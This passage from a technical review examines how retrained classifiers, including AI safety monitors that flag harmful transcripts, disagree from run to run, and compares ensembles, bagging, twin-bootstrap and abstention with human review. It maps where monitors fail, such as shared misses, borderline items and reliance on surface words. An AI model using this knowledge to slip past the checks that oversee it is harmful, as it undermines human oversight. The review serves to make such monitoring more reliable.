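| Data order | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Attention temperature | 0.041 | 0.014 |
| Sum of the four | 0.282 | 0.102 |
| Reported total instability | 0.282 | 0.102 |
| Part of the total attributed to seeds | 0.232 | 0.028 |

A language model uses attention to weigh the parts of a text against each other, and the attention temperature controls how concentrated those weights are. Temperature is a setting, so it is not a source of variation between ordinary retraining runs unless the team changes it.

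The figures are too inconsistent to rank the four effects, although dropout is the largest for both detectors. The effects should account only for the instability that comes from seeds, but they add up exactly to the total, which also includes verdicts that changed because of the altered text. For SIFT, the figure for dropout alone is larger than the figure for all seed variation together. It would also be surprising for the effects to add up exactly if training amplifies small differences.

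The main claim of Mohammad and colleagues, that more than 80% of detector instability comes from random seeds, holds for only one of their six detectors. For the other five, the share is 27 to 30% by their own figures. The design is worth copying, with an added condition in which all sources vary at once, but a team should not conclude from these numbers that removing dropout will stabilize its monitor.

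### Searching for the most different good model

Retraining produces only the models that a particular algorithm tends to find. Other models may fit the data just as well and give different answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* measures this possibility directly. It starts from a baseline classifier $h_0$ with training error $R(h_0)$ and considers every classifier $h$ of the same type whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ higher:

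$$S_\varepsilon = \{h : R(h) \le R(h_0) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Ambiguity is the share of items that at least one classifier in this set labels differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if the team replaced the baseline with one other classifier from the set:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{h\in S_\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],$$

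$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S_\varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy because it can use a different competitor for each item, while discrepancy must use the same one for all items.

Equally accurate classifiers can disagree on many items. Suppose 100 items have two yes-or-no features, with 25 items for each combination of answers, and an item is positive if exactly one answer is yes. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four different classifiers achieve this, each with a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. Any two disagree on 50 items, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever one is chosen,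 every item gets a different label from at least one of the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

Discrepancy can't exceed $2R(h_0)+\varepsilon$, which follows from applying the first section's upper bound on churn to the baseline and a competitor with error $R(h_0)+\varepsilon$. The example reaches this bound.

The method finds discrepancy by searching for the classifier that disagrees with the baseline on the most items without exceeding the error limit. To find ambiguity, it searches for the most accurate classifier that labels each item differently from the baseline. If that classifier is within the error limit, the item is ambiguous. An optimization program can solve these problems exactly for linear classifiers. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a competitor only one percentage point less accurate than the best model changed more than 17% of the predictions. For 44% of people, the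 prediction depended on the choice of model.

Neither figure is a forecast of churn. If one in a hundred retrained models would change an item's label, that item counts fully towards ambiguity, but two retrained models would disagree about it only about 2% of the time. The share of items with any dissent among sampled replicates also rises with the number of replicates, so a report that gives the share should also give that number.

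Retraining could miss some of the competing models no matter how many times it is repeated, because training usually minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* warns that models that nearly minimize the substitute can differ greatly from models that nearly minimize the error rate.

Sampling retrainings better predicts what will happen when a team next updates its monitor. The search is more useful when someone contests a flag and wants to know whether an equally accurate monitor would have cleared them. It is also useful when the person selecting the model has an interest in particular verdicts, because they may not choose a typical model.

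### Jordan's argument about test accuracy

Jordan argues that run-to-run differences in test accuracy don't mean that some seeds produce better models. The evidence comes from 60,000 training runs of a CIFAR-10 image classifier at each of four training lengths, with only the seed changing. After 64 passes through the training data, average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The luckiest runs exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

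To test whether these seeds were better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. Retraining many times and keeping the highest scorer would therefore not have helped on other images.

Jordan explains the pattern by treating errors on different images as independent across runs. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. Under independence, the variance of accuracy on a test set of $n$ images is

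$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of only about 0.03 points for the standard deviation in the models' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on the whole population of images from which the test set came.

The formula also connects accuracy to churn. For image $i$, two runs differ in whether they are right with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. If $D$ is the average of this over the test set, the standard deviation of accuracy is

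$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}.$$

For the predicted 0.145 points, $D$ is 4.2%. Exactly one of two runs is therefore correct on about 420 of the 10,000 images, although their error counts typically differ by only about 20.

For monitors, the relevant $n$ can be much smaller. Suppose a test set contains 200 harmful transcripts and two retrained monitors disagree on 10% of them. If errors are independent, the standard deviation will be 1.6 points for the detection rate across seeds and 2.2 points for the difference between two seeds. A seed with a detection rate 3 points higher than another's may be no better on new harmful transcripts.

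### Individual cases and shifted data

Runs with equal true accuracy can still label individual items differently. Of Jordan's runs, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Both images were classified correctly in 21.83% of runs, almost exactly the 21.97% expected under independence, so success on one was of practically no use in predicting success on the other. If anything, Jordan's result strengthens the case that such labels are arbitrary, because when no run is better overall, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one run's answer about a disputed item.

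Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that churn was higher among misclassified images but also occurred among correctly classified ones. A monitor that correctly flags a harmful transcript today may therefore miss it after retraining.

Jordan also found limits to his conclusion about true accuracy. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points against a prediction of 0.22, so some of those models really were better than others. Real differences also appeared when the learning rate was high enough to reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large produced substantial differences in true accuracy, while the smaller BERT-base showed little. Running several seeds and keeping the best on validation data can therefore be worthwhile for BERT-large, but for BERT-base the best run is mostly the result of chance.

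Jordan found large differences in true accuracy between runs when the training and test data came from different distributions, and this is the limit that matters most for oversight. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) had described this problem as underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently on other data.

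Suppose nearly all harmful requests in a training set use certain words and also ask for step-by-step instructions. One replicate may rely mostly on the words and another on the request for instructions. Both will do well on a test set from the same source. If users start to avoid the words, the first replicate will miss requests that the second still detects. The original test set could not have shown which was the better monitor, because both clues led to the same labels there.

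Jordan's split-half comparison can detect such differences if the team has labeled examples of the new material. The team runs the stored replicates on those examples, splits the examples into two halves with related items kept together, and checks whether the replicates that do well on one half also do well on the other. With 20 replicates and no real differences between them, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.23, so a value of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. A correlation of 0.8 would be good evidence that some replicates are better on the new material, which would give the team a reason to choose among them.

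## Reducing disagreement with ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote over their labels. The models' random deviations partly cancel, so two ensembles tend to agree more often than two single models. The size of the improvement depends on how evenly the possible models split on an item and on whether the members of an ensemble differ in whatever caused the disagreement.

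### Majority voting

Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible models would flag an item, and that an ensemble consists of $k$ independent models. If $k$ is odd, there are no ties, and the ensemble flags the item with probability

$$q = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and five models, the chances of exactly three, four and five flags are 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%, which add up to $q = 0.991$. A second independent ensemble has the same $q$, so the two disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, or 1.7%, compared with 18% for two single models.

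| Models per ensemble | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.55$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 27% | 43% | 48% |
| 25 | below 0.01% | 3.4% | 26% | 42% |
| 101 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 4% | 26% |

Voting needs more models to reduce disagreement on borderline items than on clear ones. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between $p$ and one half. Reducing disagreement to 10% takes about 63 models per ensemble if $p$ is 0.6, and about 260 if it is 0.55. If the possible models split exactly evenly, adding more models to each ensemble does not reduce disagreement.

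How much ensembling reduces a monitor's churn therefore depends on its mix of items. Suppose that out of 10,000 transcripts, 800 have a $p$ of 0.9, 200 borderline ones have a $p$ of 0.6, and the rest get the same label from every model. Two single models disagree on about 240 transcripts, 96 of them borderline. Two ensembles of five disagree on about 100, of which 87 are borderline, and two ensembles of 25 disagree on about 52, nearly all borderline. Most of the reduction comes from the first few models, and the disagreements that remain are the hardest to remove.

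Majority voting across an ensemble makes labels more repeatable but doesn't ensure that they are correct. If 70% of the models that training could produce miss a certain harmful transcript, a large ensemble will miss it nearly every time.

### Averaging scores

An ensemble can also average its members' scores and compare the result with a threshold $t$. If an item's score varies normally between models, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ independent scores has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The ensemble then flags the item with probability

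$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\mu-t)}{\sigma}\right).$$

If 60% of single models flag an item, two ensembles that average their models' scores disagree on it 41% of the time with five models each and 18% of the time with 25 models each. Ensembles that vote disagree 43% and 26% of the time. Averaging does better here because voting ignores how far each score is from the threshold.

Voting is safer than averaging if one model may produce an extreme score. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 average 0.57, so at a threshold of 0.5 an averaging ensemble flags the item because of one model, while a vote clears it by two to one. Voting also works better with models whose score scales have shifted, since each can use its own threshold. A team that averages scores should set the threshold using the ensemble's output, because averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle and a threshold chosen for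 one model may give the ensemble a different false-positive rate.

### What the members have to differ in

Both formulas assume that every member of both ensembles is an independent draw from the whole learning process. A team with one dataset can't fully meet this assumption. It can build a deep ensemble, in which all members train on the same data with different seeds, or use bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"), in which each member trains on its own bootstrap sample. Leo Breiman proposed bagging in 1996 to stabilize unstable learning algorithms.

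The crossed design described earlier shows what a deep ensemble can achieve. If the variance of a score splits into parts due to the data, the seed and their interaction, the variance of a deep ensemble's average score is

$$\sigma_D^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{DS}^2}{k}.$$

Adding members to an ensemble shrinks only the second term. If the data account for two thirds of the variance, even an infinitely large deep ensemble removes just the remaining third.

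When the data never change, $\sigma_D^2$ is zero and deep ensembles work well. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, tested this on five image tasks and one phishing-website task, running each method five times on an unchanged training set. Ensembles of five networks cut churn by 51 to 76%. Churn fell from 14.6% to 6.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 2.3% to 0.5% on the phishing task. Accuracy rose on every task except phishing, where it fell by 0.2 points.

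### Nine chemistry benchmarks

In a May 2026 study, Prastalo and Jablonka looked at retraining when the data do change. Their classifiers predict whether a molecule or material has some property, such as toxicity or the ability to cross from the blood into the brain. For each of nine benchmarks, they trained a small neural network on each of ten bootstrap samples, with new initial weights each time. As mentioned earlier, the retrained networks were similar in accuracy but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the labels.

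They then tested six remedies in the same way: deep ensembles of five, bagging with two and with five models, a new method called twin-bootstrap, and two kinds of averaging that need less computation. Dropout averaging runs one network 20 times with random neurons switched off and averages the outputs. Weight averaging takes the network's weights after each pass through the data in the second half of training and uses their mean. The table gives churn in percent for one model and for the four methods that use several.

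| Benchmark | Training items | One model | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging, 2 models | Bagging, 5 models | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 304 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| CYP2D6-Sub | 427 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Pgp | 780 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| BACE | 968 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| TADF | 1,007 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| MOF-thermal | 1,251 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
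| BBB-Martins | 1,300 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| BBBP | 1,305 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| AMES | 4,658 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Bagging with five models cut churn by 40 to 54% on every benchmark and, according to Prastalo and Jablonka, did not reduce accuracy, but it required five times as much training. Deep ensembles, dropout averaging and weight averaging had no consistent effect, with changes in churn ranging from −22% to +13% across the benchmarks. Deep ensembles reduced churn on MOF-thermal but changed it by less than one percentage point on the other eight benchmarks.

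The formula for deep ensembles explains this result. All five members of each ensemble trained on the same bootstrap sample, so averaging them left the effect of that sample in place. The result also suggests that the seed contributed little to churn in these small networks, unlike in the image classifiers that Bahri and Jiang tested. Whether a deep ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on which source of variation dominates, which a team can determine with the crossed design before training one.

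Averages over the test set hide some of the instability. On CYP2D6-Sub, where 30% of the test molecules are positive, single models disagreed about 25.1% of the positives but only 8.2% of the negatives. Rankings can also stay unstable after churn falls. On AMES, bagging roughly halved churn, but the Jaccard overlap between two retrainings' ten highest-scoring molecules rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Although 89% of the single models' top ten were positive, each retraining picked mostly different molecules.

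### Twin-bootstrap training

Twin-bootstrap trains two networks, A and B, at the same time and penalizes them for disagreeing. Each network has its own bootstrap sample. At every training step:

1. The algorithm draws one small batch from A's sample and one from B's.
2. Both networks make predictions for both batches.
3. Each network incurs the usual loss for errors on its own batch.
4. The algorithm adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the symmetric KL divergence between the two networks' predictions, computed over both batches.
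5. It updates both networks to reduce the total.

The final classifier averages the two networks' predictions. With $\lambda = 0$, the procedure is ordinary bagging with two models. The penalty discourages each network from learning patterns that hold only in its own sample.

Prastalo and Jablonka chose $\lambda$ for twin-bootstrap on BACE. They tried six values from 1 to 300 and picked 300, the largest that kept accuracy within two points of a single model's. They then used this value on the other eight benchmarks. Twin-bootstrap's churn was lower than that of two-model bagging, which takes about as much compute to train, by a median of 45%. Twin-bootstrap did better than five-model bagging on five of the eight benchmarks and worse on three.

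Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but on MOF-thermal it fell by 7.1. The method can reduce accuracy much more with pretrained networks, which have already learned from other data. With the same $\lambda$, accuracy dropped by 26 points on a bird-photo benchmark and by 11 to 18 points for ChemBERTa, a language model trained on chemical formulas. On one benchmark, ChemBERTa reached low churn by predicting the more common class for every molecule.

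Repeating the selection rule for these networks gave $\lambda = 10$, which preserved accuracy and reduced churn on the bird photos from 11.1% to 5.0%. The gains for ChemBERTa were mostly modest, between 9% and 28% on five of six datasets. Most text monitors also start from a pretrained model, so a team trying twin-bootstrap would have to tune the penalty on its own task and check that accuracy does not drop.

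### A test that favours bagging

The chemistry study's design favors bagging over single models and deep ensembles because all replicates drew their bootstrap samples from one fixed pool of training molecules. The training sets of two single models, or of two deep ensembles, share only about 40% of that pool. Five bootstrap samples together cover more than 99% of it, so two bagged ensembles are trained on almost exactly the same molecules. With enough members, churn between two bagged ensembles would reach zero, even if a newly collected pool would have produced quite different labels.

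Some of the 40 to 54% reduction may therefore disappear when a team retrains on new data. A fairer test would draw several outer samples, each standing in for a new dataset, build a complete bagged ensemble by resampling within each one, and compare the ensembles. The comparison between twin-bootstrap and two-model bagging doesn't have this problem, because both methods draw two samples from the pool.

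There are other reasons to treat the percentages as approximate. The paper presents its main comparison as an average over three ways of splitting each dataset into training and test data, but the numbers match only one of the splits. Across all three, five-model bagging cut churn by 35 to 62%. The paper also lists one benchmark as excluded for poor accuracy even though the classifier beat the majority-class baseline by 11.9 points, and only five were required.

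The main results come from networks with two hidden layers, trained on at most 4,658 examples. Bagging also helped a graph network, which takes a molecule's atoms and bonds directly as input, reducing churn on BACE from 23.0% to 10.6% and raising accuracy by 4.5 points. The study includes no text classifiers, so its figures may not apply to moderation models or language-model judges.

### The stability guarantee for bagging

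Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that bagging stabilizes any learning algorithm whose scores lie in a fixed range. Their definition of stability concerns the removal of one training example. Let $s(x)$ be the score of test item $x$ after training on all $n$ examples, and $s_{-i}(x)$ the score after training without example $i$. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every dataset and every test item,

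$$\#\{\,i : |s(x)-s_{-i}(x)| > \varepsilon\,\} \;\le\; \delta n.$$

In other words, at most a share $\delta$ of the training examples can change the score by more than $\varepsilon$ when removed. Let $r$ be the probability that a given example appears in a given member's training sample, or "bag". Up to a constant factor, a bagged algorithm with enough bags meets the definition whenever

$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

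For bags containing half of the data, $r/(1-r)$ is 1. For ordinary bootstrap samples it is about 1.7.

The reason is easiest to see if each example enters each bag independently with probability $r$ and scores lie between 0 and 1. Removing example $i$ leaves the average over the bags that did not contain it. The ensemble's score therefore changes by $r d_i$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the average score from bags with the example and the average from bags without it. Across bags, the variance of a score between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, and example $i$ accounts for $r(1-r)d_i^2$ of it. These contributions can't add up to more than the total, so

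$$\sum_{i=1}^n (r d_i)^2 \le \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

When each bag contains half the dataset, the limit is 1/4, so at most 25 examples can each change the score by more than 0.1, regardless of the dataset's size.

The theorem holds for any learning algorithm and any data source, and it covers test items unlike anything in the training set. However, it requires many bags. With only five, the random choice of bags alone can give the average score a standard deviation of up to 0.22. The theorem also doesn't rule out large effects from a few influential examples.

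A bigger limitation is that retraining on a fresh sample replaces every example. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee from one example to several, but small changes can accumulate. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of a score across fresh samples of independent examples is at most the sum of the expected squared changes. With half-size bags, that sum may be as large as 1/4, the highest variance possible for a score between 0 and 1. Bags with a tenth of the data would limit the standard deviation to 0.17, but each member would have fewer examples to learn from.

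A stable score also doesn't guarantee a stable label, since a tiny change can carry the score across the threshold. Voting has the same problem. The theorem applies to the share of members that flag an item, because that share is a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't apply to whether the share exceeds one half. A classifier can decline to label items this close to the threshold, an option the next section examines.

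A more stable classifier is not necessarily more accurate. Nixon and colleagues found in 2020 that bootstrapping the members of a neural ensemble does not necessarily improve its accuracy, so a team that adopts bagging to reduce churn should measure accuracy separately.

### Cheaper ways to reduce churn

An ensemble of $k$ models costs about $k$ times as much to train and to run. This hardly matters for activation probes, but it can rule out an ensemble of large reward models. Several methods keep only one model for use:

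| Method | Training cost | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling an ensemble of two | 3 times | The ensemble's average scores |
| Co-distillation | 2 times | The true labels, with a penalty for differing from a twin |
| Label smoothing | Once | Less extreme versions of the true labels |
| Training towards the previous model | Once, if an old model exists | A mixture of the true labels and the old model's scores |

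Distillation first trains the ensemble and then trains one more model to reproduce its output. Co-distillation trains two models together on the same data and keeps only one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the two methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, distilling two models reduced churn from 15.2% to 12.9%, and co-distillation reduced it to 11.5% with less compute. Co-distillation also reduced churn more on their four other datasets. The researchers held the training data fixed, so the results don't show what would happen with a new data sample.

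Label smoothing replaces labels of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, which discourages extreme scores. In Bahri and Jiang's experiments, it lowered churn on all six tasks, by 7 to 44%. Their variant, which also moves each label towards the average label of similar training examples, lowered churn by 24 to 54%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they selected each method's settings using its accuracy and churn on the test set.

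Lower confidence may not be the reason churn falls. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead rewarded the model for confident predictions, churn on ImageNet also fell slightly, from 15.2% to 14.9%. Calibration worsened, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points.

### Staying close to the previous model

Cormier and colleagues reduce churn between versions by changing the labels on which the new model trains. Write the true label $y$ as +1 or −1, and let $f(x)$ be the old model's score, whose sign gives its predicted label. The new training target is

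$$\tilde y = \begin{cases}\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model was right,}\\ \varepsilon y & \text{if it was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are settings between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5 and the true label is +1. If the old model gave a score of 0.2, the new target is 0.6. If it gave −0.8, the new target is 0.5, which has the correct sign but half the magnitude of the true label.

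They tested this with three algorithms on three datasets, where the new version had more training examples and a few more features than the old one. Churn between the versions fell in all nine cases, by 14 to 46%. Accuracy was usually about the same as without the method. In one case, though, an ordinary update raised accuracy from 64.5% to 65.1%, while an update using the method raised it to only 64.7%.

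A method that ties a model closely to its predecessor suppresses corrections as well as new errors, and similar accuracy can hide the lost corrections. Cormier and colleagues report the ratio of corrections to new errors alongside churn, so each can be calculated separately. In eight of the nine cases, the tied model corrected 13 to 43% fewer of the old model's errors than an ordinary update did. It also made fewer new errors in all nine, which is why accuracy barely changed.

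For a monitor, the two effects may not be equally important. If a team retrains because the old monitor missed a form of misuse, the method weakens the training targets for the errors the team most wants to correct. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 restores those targets to full strength, although churn tended to rise with $\varepsilon$ in the one case that Cormier and colleagues plotted. Before deploying the new version, the team should count how many of the known misses it catches, because low churn and unchanged accuracy would not show whether those misses remain.

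## Acting on disagreement: abstention, human review and consensus classes

Even in a large ensemble, the models disagree on some items. A team can let a voting rule decide those items, or decline to label them and give them to a person. Neither option corrects errors that all the models share, because the models agree on those items.

### Majority, unanimity and any-flag rules

Besides majority voting, a team can use a unanimity rule, which flags an item only if all the models do, or an any-flag rule, which flags it if at least one model does. Suppose three monitors check 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Each monitor misses 20 of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones.

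If the monitors make their errors independently, all three miss a harmful transcript with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the any-flag rule misses about one harmful transcript in total. At least one monitor flags a given harmless transcript with probability 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059, which gives 582 false alarms.

The last two columns of the table assume instead that the monitors share half of their errors. All three miss the same 10 harmful transcripts and flag the same 99 harmless ones, and they make their other errors independently.

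| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, half of errors shared | False alarms, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20 | 198 | 20 | 198 |
| Any flag | 1 | 582 | 10 | 393 |
| Majority | 10 | 12 | 13 | 102 |
| Unanimity | 49 | 0 | 37 | 99 |

Majority voting reduces both kinds of error in both cases, but no rule can remove the errors that all three monitors make. When half of the errors are shared, the unanimity rule flags 162 transcripts, 99 of them harmless. Replicates of one learning process tend to share many errors. In the BoolQ runs described earlier, any two models shared about four fifths of their errors.

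Requiring all models to agree before flagging an item can also make flags less repeatable. If 90% of possible models would flag an item, two single models disagree about it 18% of the time. Three independent models all flag it with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, so two panels of three that each require unanimity disagree about 40% of the time. With majority voting, the panels disagree only 5% of the time. Flagging an item when any one model flags it causes the same problem for items that 10% of models would flag.

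### An ensemble that abstains

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, little better than a coin toss.

Majority voting always produces a label for such cases, even if 51 models vote one way and 50 the other. Cooper and colleagues therefore changed bagging so that the ensemble can abstain from giving a label. It computes an item's self-consistency from its members' votes and returns the majority label only if that value reaches a chosen minimum. They used 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree on the label.

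The experiments covered two versions. In the "simple" version, the voters are 101 single models. In the "super" version, each of the 101 voters is a bagged ensemble of 51 models, which makes the votes less divided and leads to fewer abstentions. For example, if 60% of single models would flag a case, the simple version will almost always abstain. A majority vote of 51 independent models would flag it about 93% of the time, so the super version would usually label it.

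On COMPAS, the simple version with random forests declined to label 54% of cases and the super version 11%. The error rate on the cases they labeled was 23 to 24% for the simple version and 30 to 32% for the super version, compared with 36 to 37% for single forests on all cases. The share declined depends heavily on model type. The simple version declined about 23% of cases with logistic regression and 63% with decision trees.

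Much of the improvement comes from removing cases that the models predict badly. On Old Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, single random forests had an error rate of 17%, but the error rate was close to 40% on the cases that the simple version declined to predict.

Gains in self-consistency are harder to interpret, because Cooper and colleagues count an abstention as agreeing with either label. By this measure, an ensemble that abstained on every case would be perfectly self-consistent. Reports of an abstaining ensemble's stability should therefore include how often it abstains.

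### Effects on group disparities

Cooper and colleagues also found that error rates were close to equal across demographic groups on almost all their benchmarks once they accounted for arbitrary predictions. They concluded that variation between models undermines many published findings of unfairness.

For random forests on COMPAS, however, abstention widened the error gaps between non-white and white people. The reported gap in false positives grew from 2.0 percentage points with single models to 3.2 with the simple version and 4.5 with the super version. The gap in false negatives grew from 0.9 points with single models to 3.7 with the simple version and 2.4 with the super version.

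The reported gaps are also much smaller than they would be under the usual definitions. A false-positive rate is normally the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model predicted would reoffend. The paper defines it that way, but its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to the error rate. For non-white people they are 18.0% and 19.0%, and the error rate is 36.9%. This is possible only if both rates are shares of the whole group. Dividing by the number of actual non-reoffenders and reoffenders, which the paper's other figures imply, gives approximately:

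| Random forests on COMPAS (non-white / white) | Single model | Simple | Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | none | 54% / 54% | 11% / 11% |
| Error rate on labeled cases | 37% / 36% | 23% / 24% | 32% / 30% |
| Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | 35% / 26% | 20% / 10% | 30% / 17% |
| Reoffenders predicted not to reoffend | 39% / 51% | 27% / 54% | 34% / 51% |

On these figures, the gap in false negatives is 12 points for single models and 27 points for the simple version, so the claim of near-equality doesn't hold for these COMPAS models under the usual definitions.

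The simple version abstained on equal shares of the two groups. But the same figures imply that, among white people, it abstained on about 62% of those who reoffended and 48% of those who did not. A team testing an abstaining monitor should likewise measure its abstention rate separately for harmful and harmless transcripts.

### Selective ensembles

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, base abstention on a hypothesis test. Their ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular labels and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if both labels were equally popular among all possible models. If the probability is at most 5%, it returns the majority label, and otherwise it abstains. They prove that, for any item, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most popular among all possible models.

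The table compares how many votes a label needs under the two rules when there are two classes.

| Models | Selective ensemble | Self-consistency of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always abstains | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 854 |

A selective ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time if both labels were equally popular, which is above the 5% cutoff. With 1,000 models, 532 votes for one label are enough. Cooper and colleagues object that a label can reliably be the majority choice and still be arbitrary, since nearly half of the possible models would give the other label. This may not matter to a team that only wants repeatable output. If a flag can get someone's account suspended, a rule that requires stronger agreement is easier to defend.

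Black and colleagues tested their method with neural networks on seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. In experiments that changed only the seed, at least two of 24 single models disagreed on 4 to 10% of test items for six of the datasets, and on 57% for German Credit, which has only 800 examples. Selective ensembles of ten models never gave opposite labels, but they abstained on 3 to 6% of items for the six datasets and on 29% for German Credit. With twenty models per ensemble, abstention fell to 1 to 4% for the six datasets and 17% for German Credit.

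The absence of opposite labels isn't surprising. Even if the possible models split evenly on an item, the probability that ten independent models give a particular label the nine votes it needs is only 11/1,024. Two ensembles would therefore give opposite labels about 0.02% of the time. They will more often differ in whether they abstain. If 80% of possible models would flag an item, an ensemble of ten flags it 38% of the time and nearly always abstains otherwise. Abstention therefore moves some of the arbitrariness from the label to the decision to send the item for review.

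Abstaining sacrificed little accuracy, since the reported figures imply that an ordinary majority vote of the same ten models would have been right on only about half of the declined items. But the experiments only changed the seed or removed a single training example, so the low abstention rates may not hold when a team retrains on new data.

### Disagreement as a review queue

A team can keep its current model and use disagreement between replicates only to choose which items people review. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how often ten retrained networks disagreed about them. Across the nine chemistry benchmarks, the top 30% of molecules accounted for 58 to 100% of all label flips.

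The paper's summary attributes this result to a single extra retraining, but its detailed results show that the result requires all ten models. With one extra retraining, the top 30% contained 48 to 83% of the flips. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the two models used for the ranking were among the ten whose flips were counted. The ten-model figure has a bigger problem because it ranks the molecules by the same disagreements it then counts. It shows how concentrated the flips were but doesn't test how well the ranking would predict flips in new models.

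Prastalo and Jablonka also ranked molecules by a single model's predictive entropy, which requires no retraining and is highest when the model's score is near 0.5. The top 10% by entropy contained 21 to 47% of the flips, compared with 25 to 60% for the top 10% by disagreement. The disagreement figures are so close to the highest possible values that they too must come from all ten models, so the comparison doesn't establish that one extra retraining beats entropy. Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence scores did not always correspond to consistency across seeds. A team can test both rankings on replicates that weren't used to produce them.

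Reviewing disagreements does not correct shared errors. In the example where the three monitors share half of their errors, they disagree on about 320 transcripts. Even if reviewers label all of them correctly, 10 misses and 99 false alarms remain.

The remaining false alarms make up 61% of the unanimous flags, so reading a few dozen flags would reveal the problem. The misses are much harder to find because they are among more than 9,500 transcripts that all three monitors cleared. A random sample of 300 of these would contain no harmful transcript 73% of the time. A set of transcripts already known to be harmful is more useful for estimating how many all three monitors miss.

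Reviewers should also be wary of explanations that list the features behind a flag. On German Credit, Black and colleagues compared the five most important features for the same applicant in two models trained with different seeds. The two lists shared only 1.35 features on average, compared with 1.0 for two different applicants assessed by the same model. Averaging the feature scores over an ensemble made them more consistent.

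### Who handles the declined cases

Cooper and colleagues suggest leaving declined cases to a decision process that doesn't use machine learning. This requires enough reviewers to handle those cases. A monitor that checks 100,000 transcripts a day and declines to classify 3% of them leaves 3,000 a day for review.

The team also has to decide what happens to a case while it waits for review. Abstaining has the same immediate effect as clearing an AI system's action if the action goes ahead in the meantime, and the same effect as flagging it if the action is blocked. When nobody has time to review the case, this default becomes the final decision, and the ensemble works as a voting rule with an unusual threshold.

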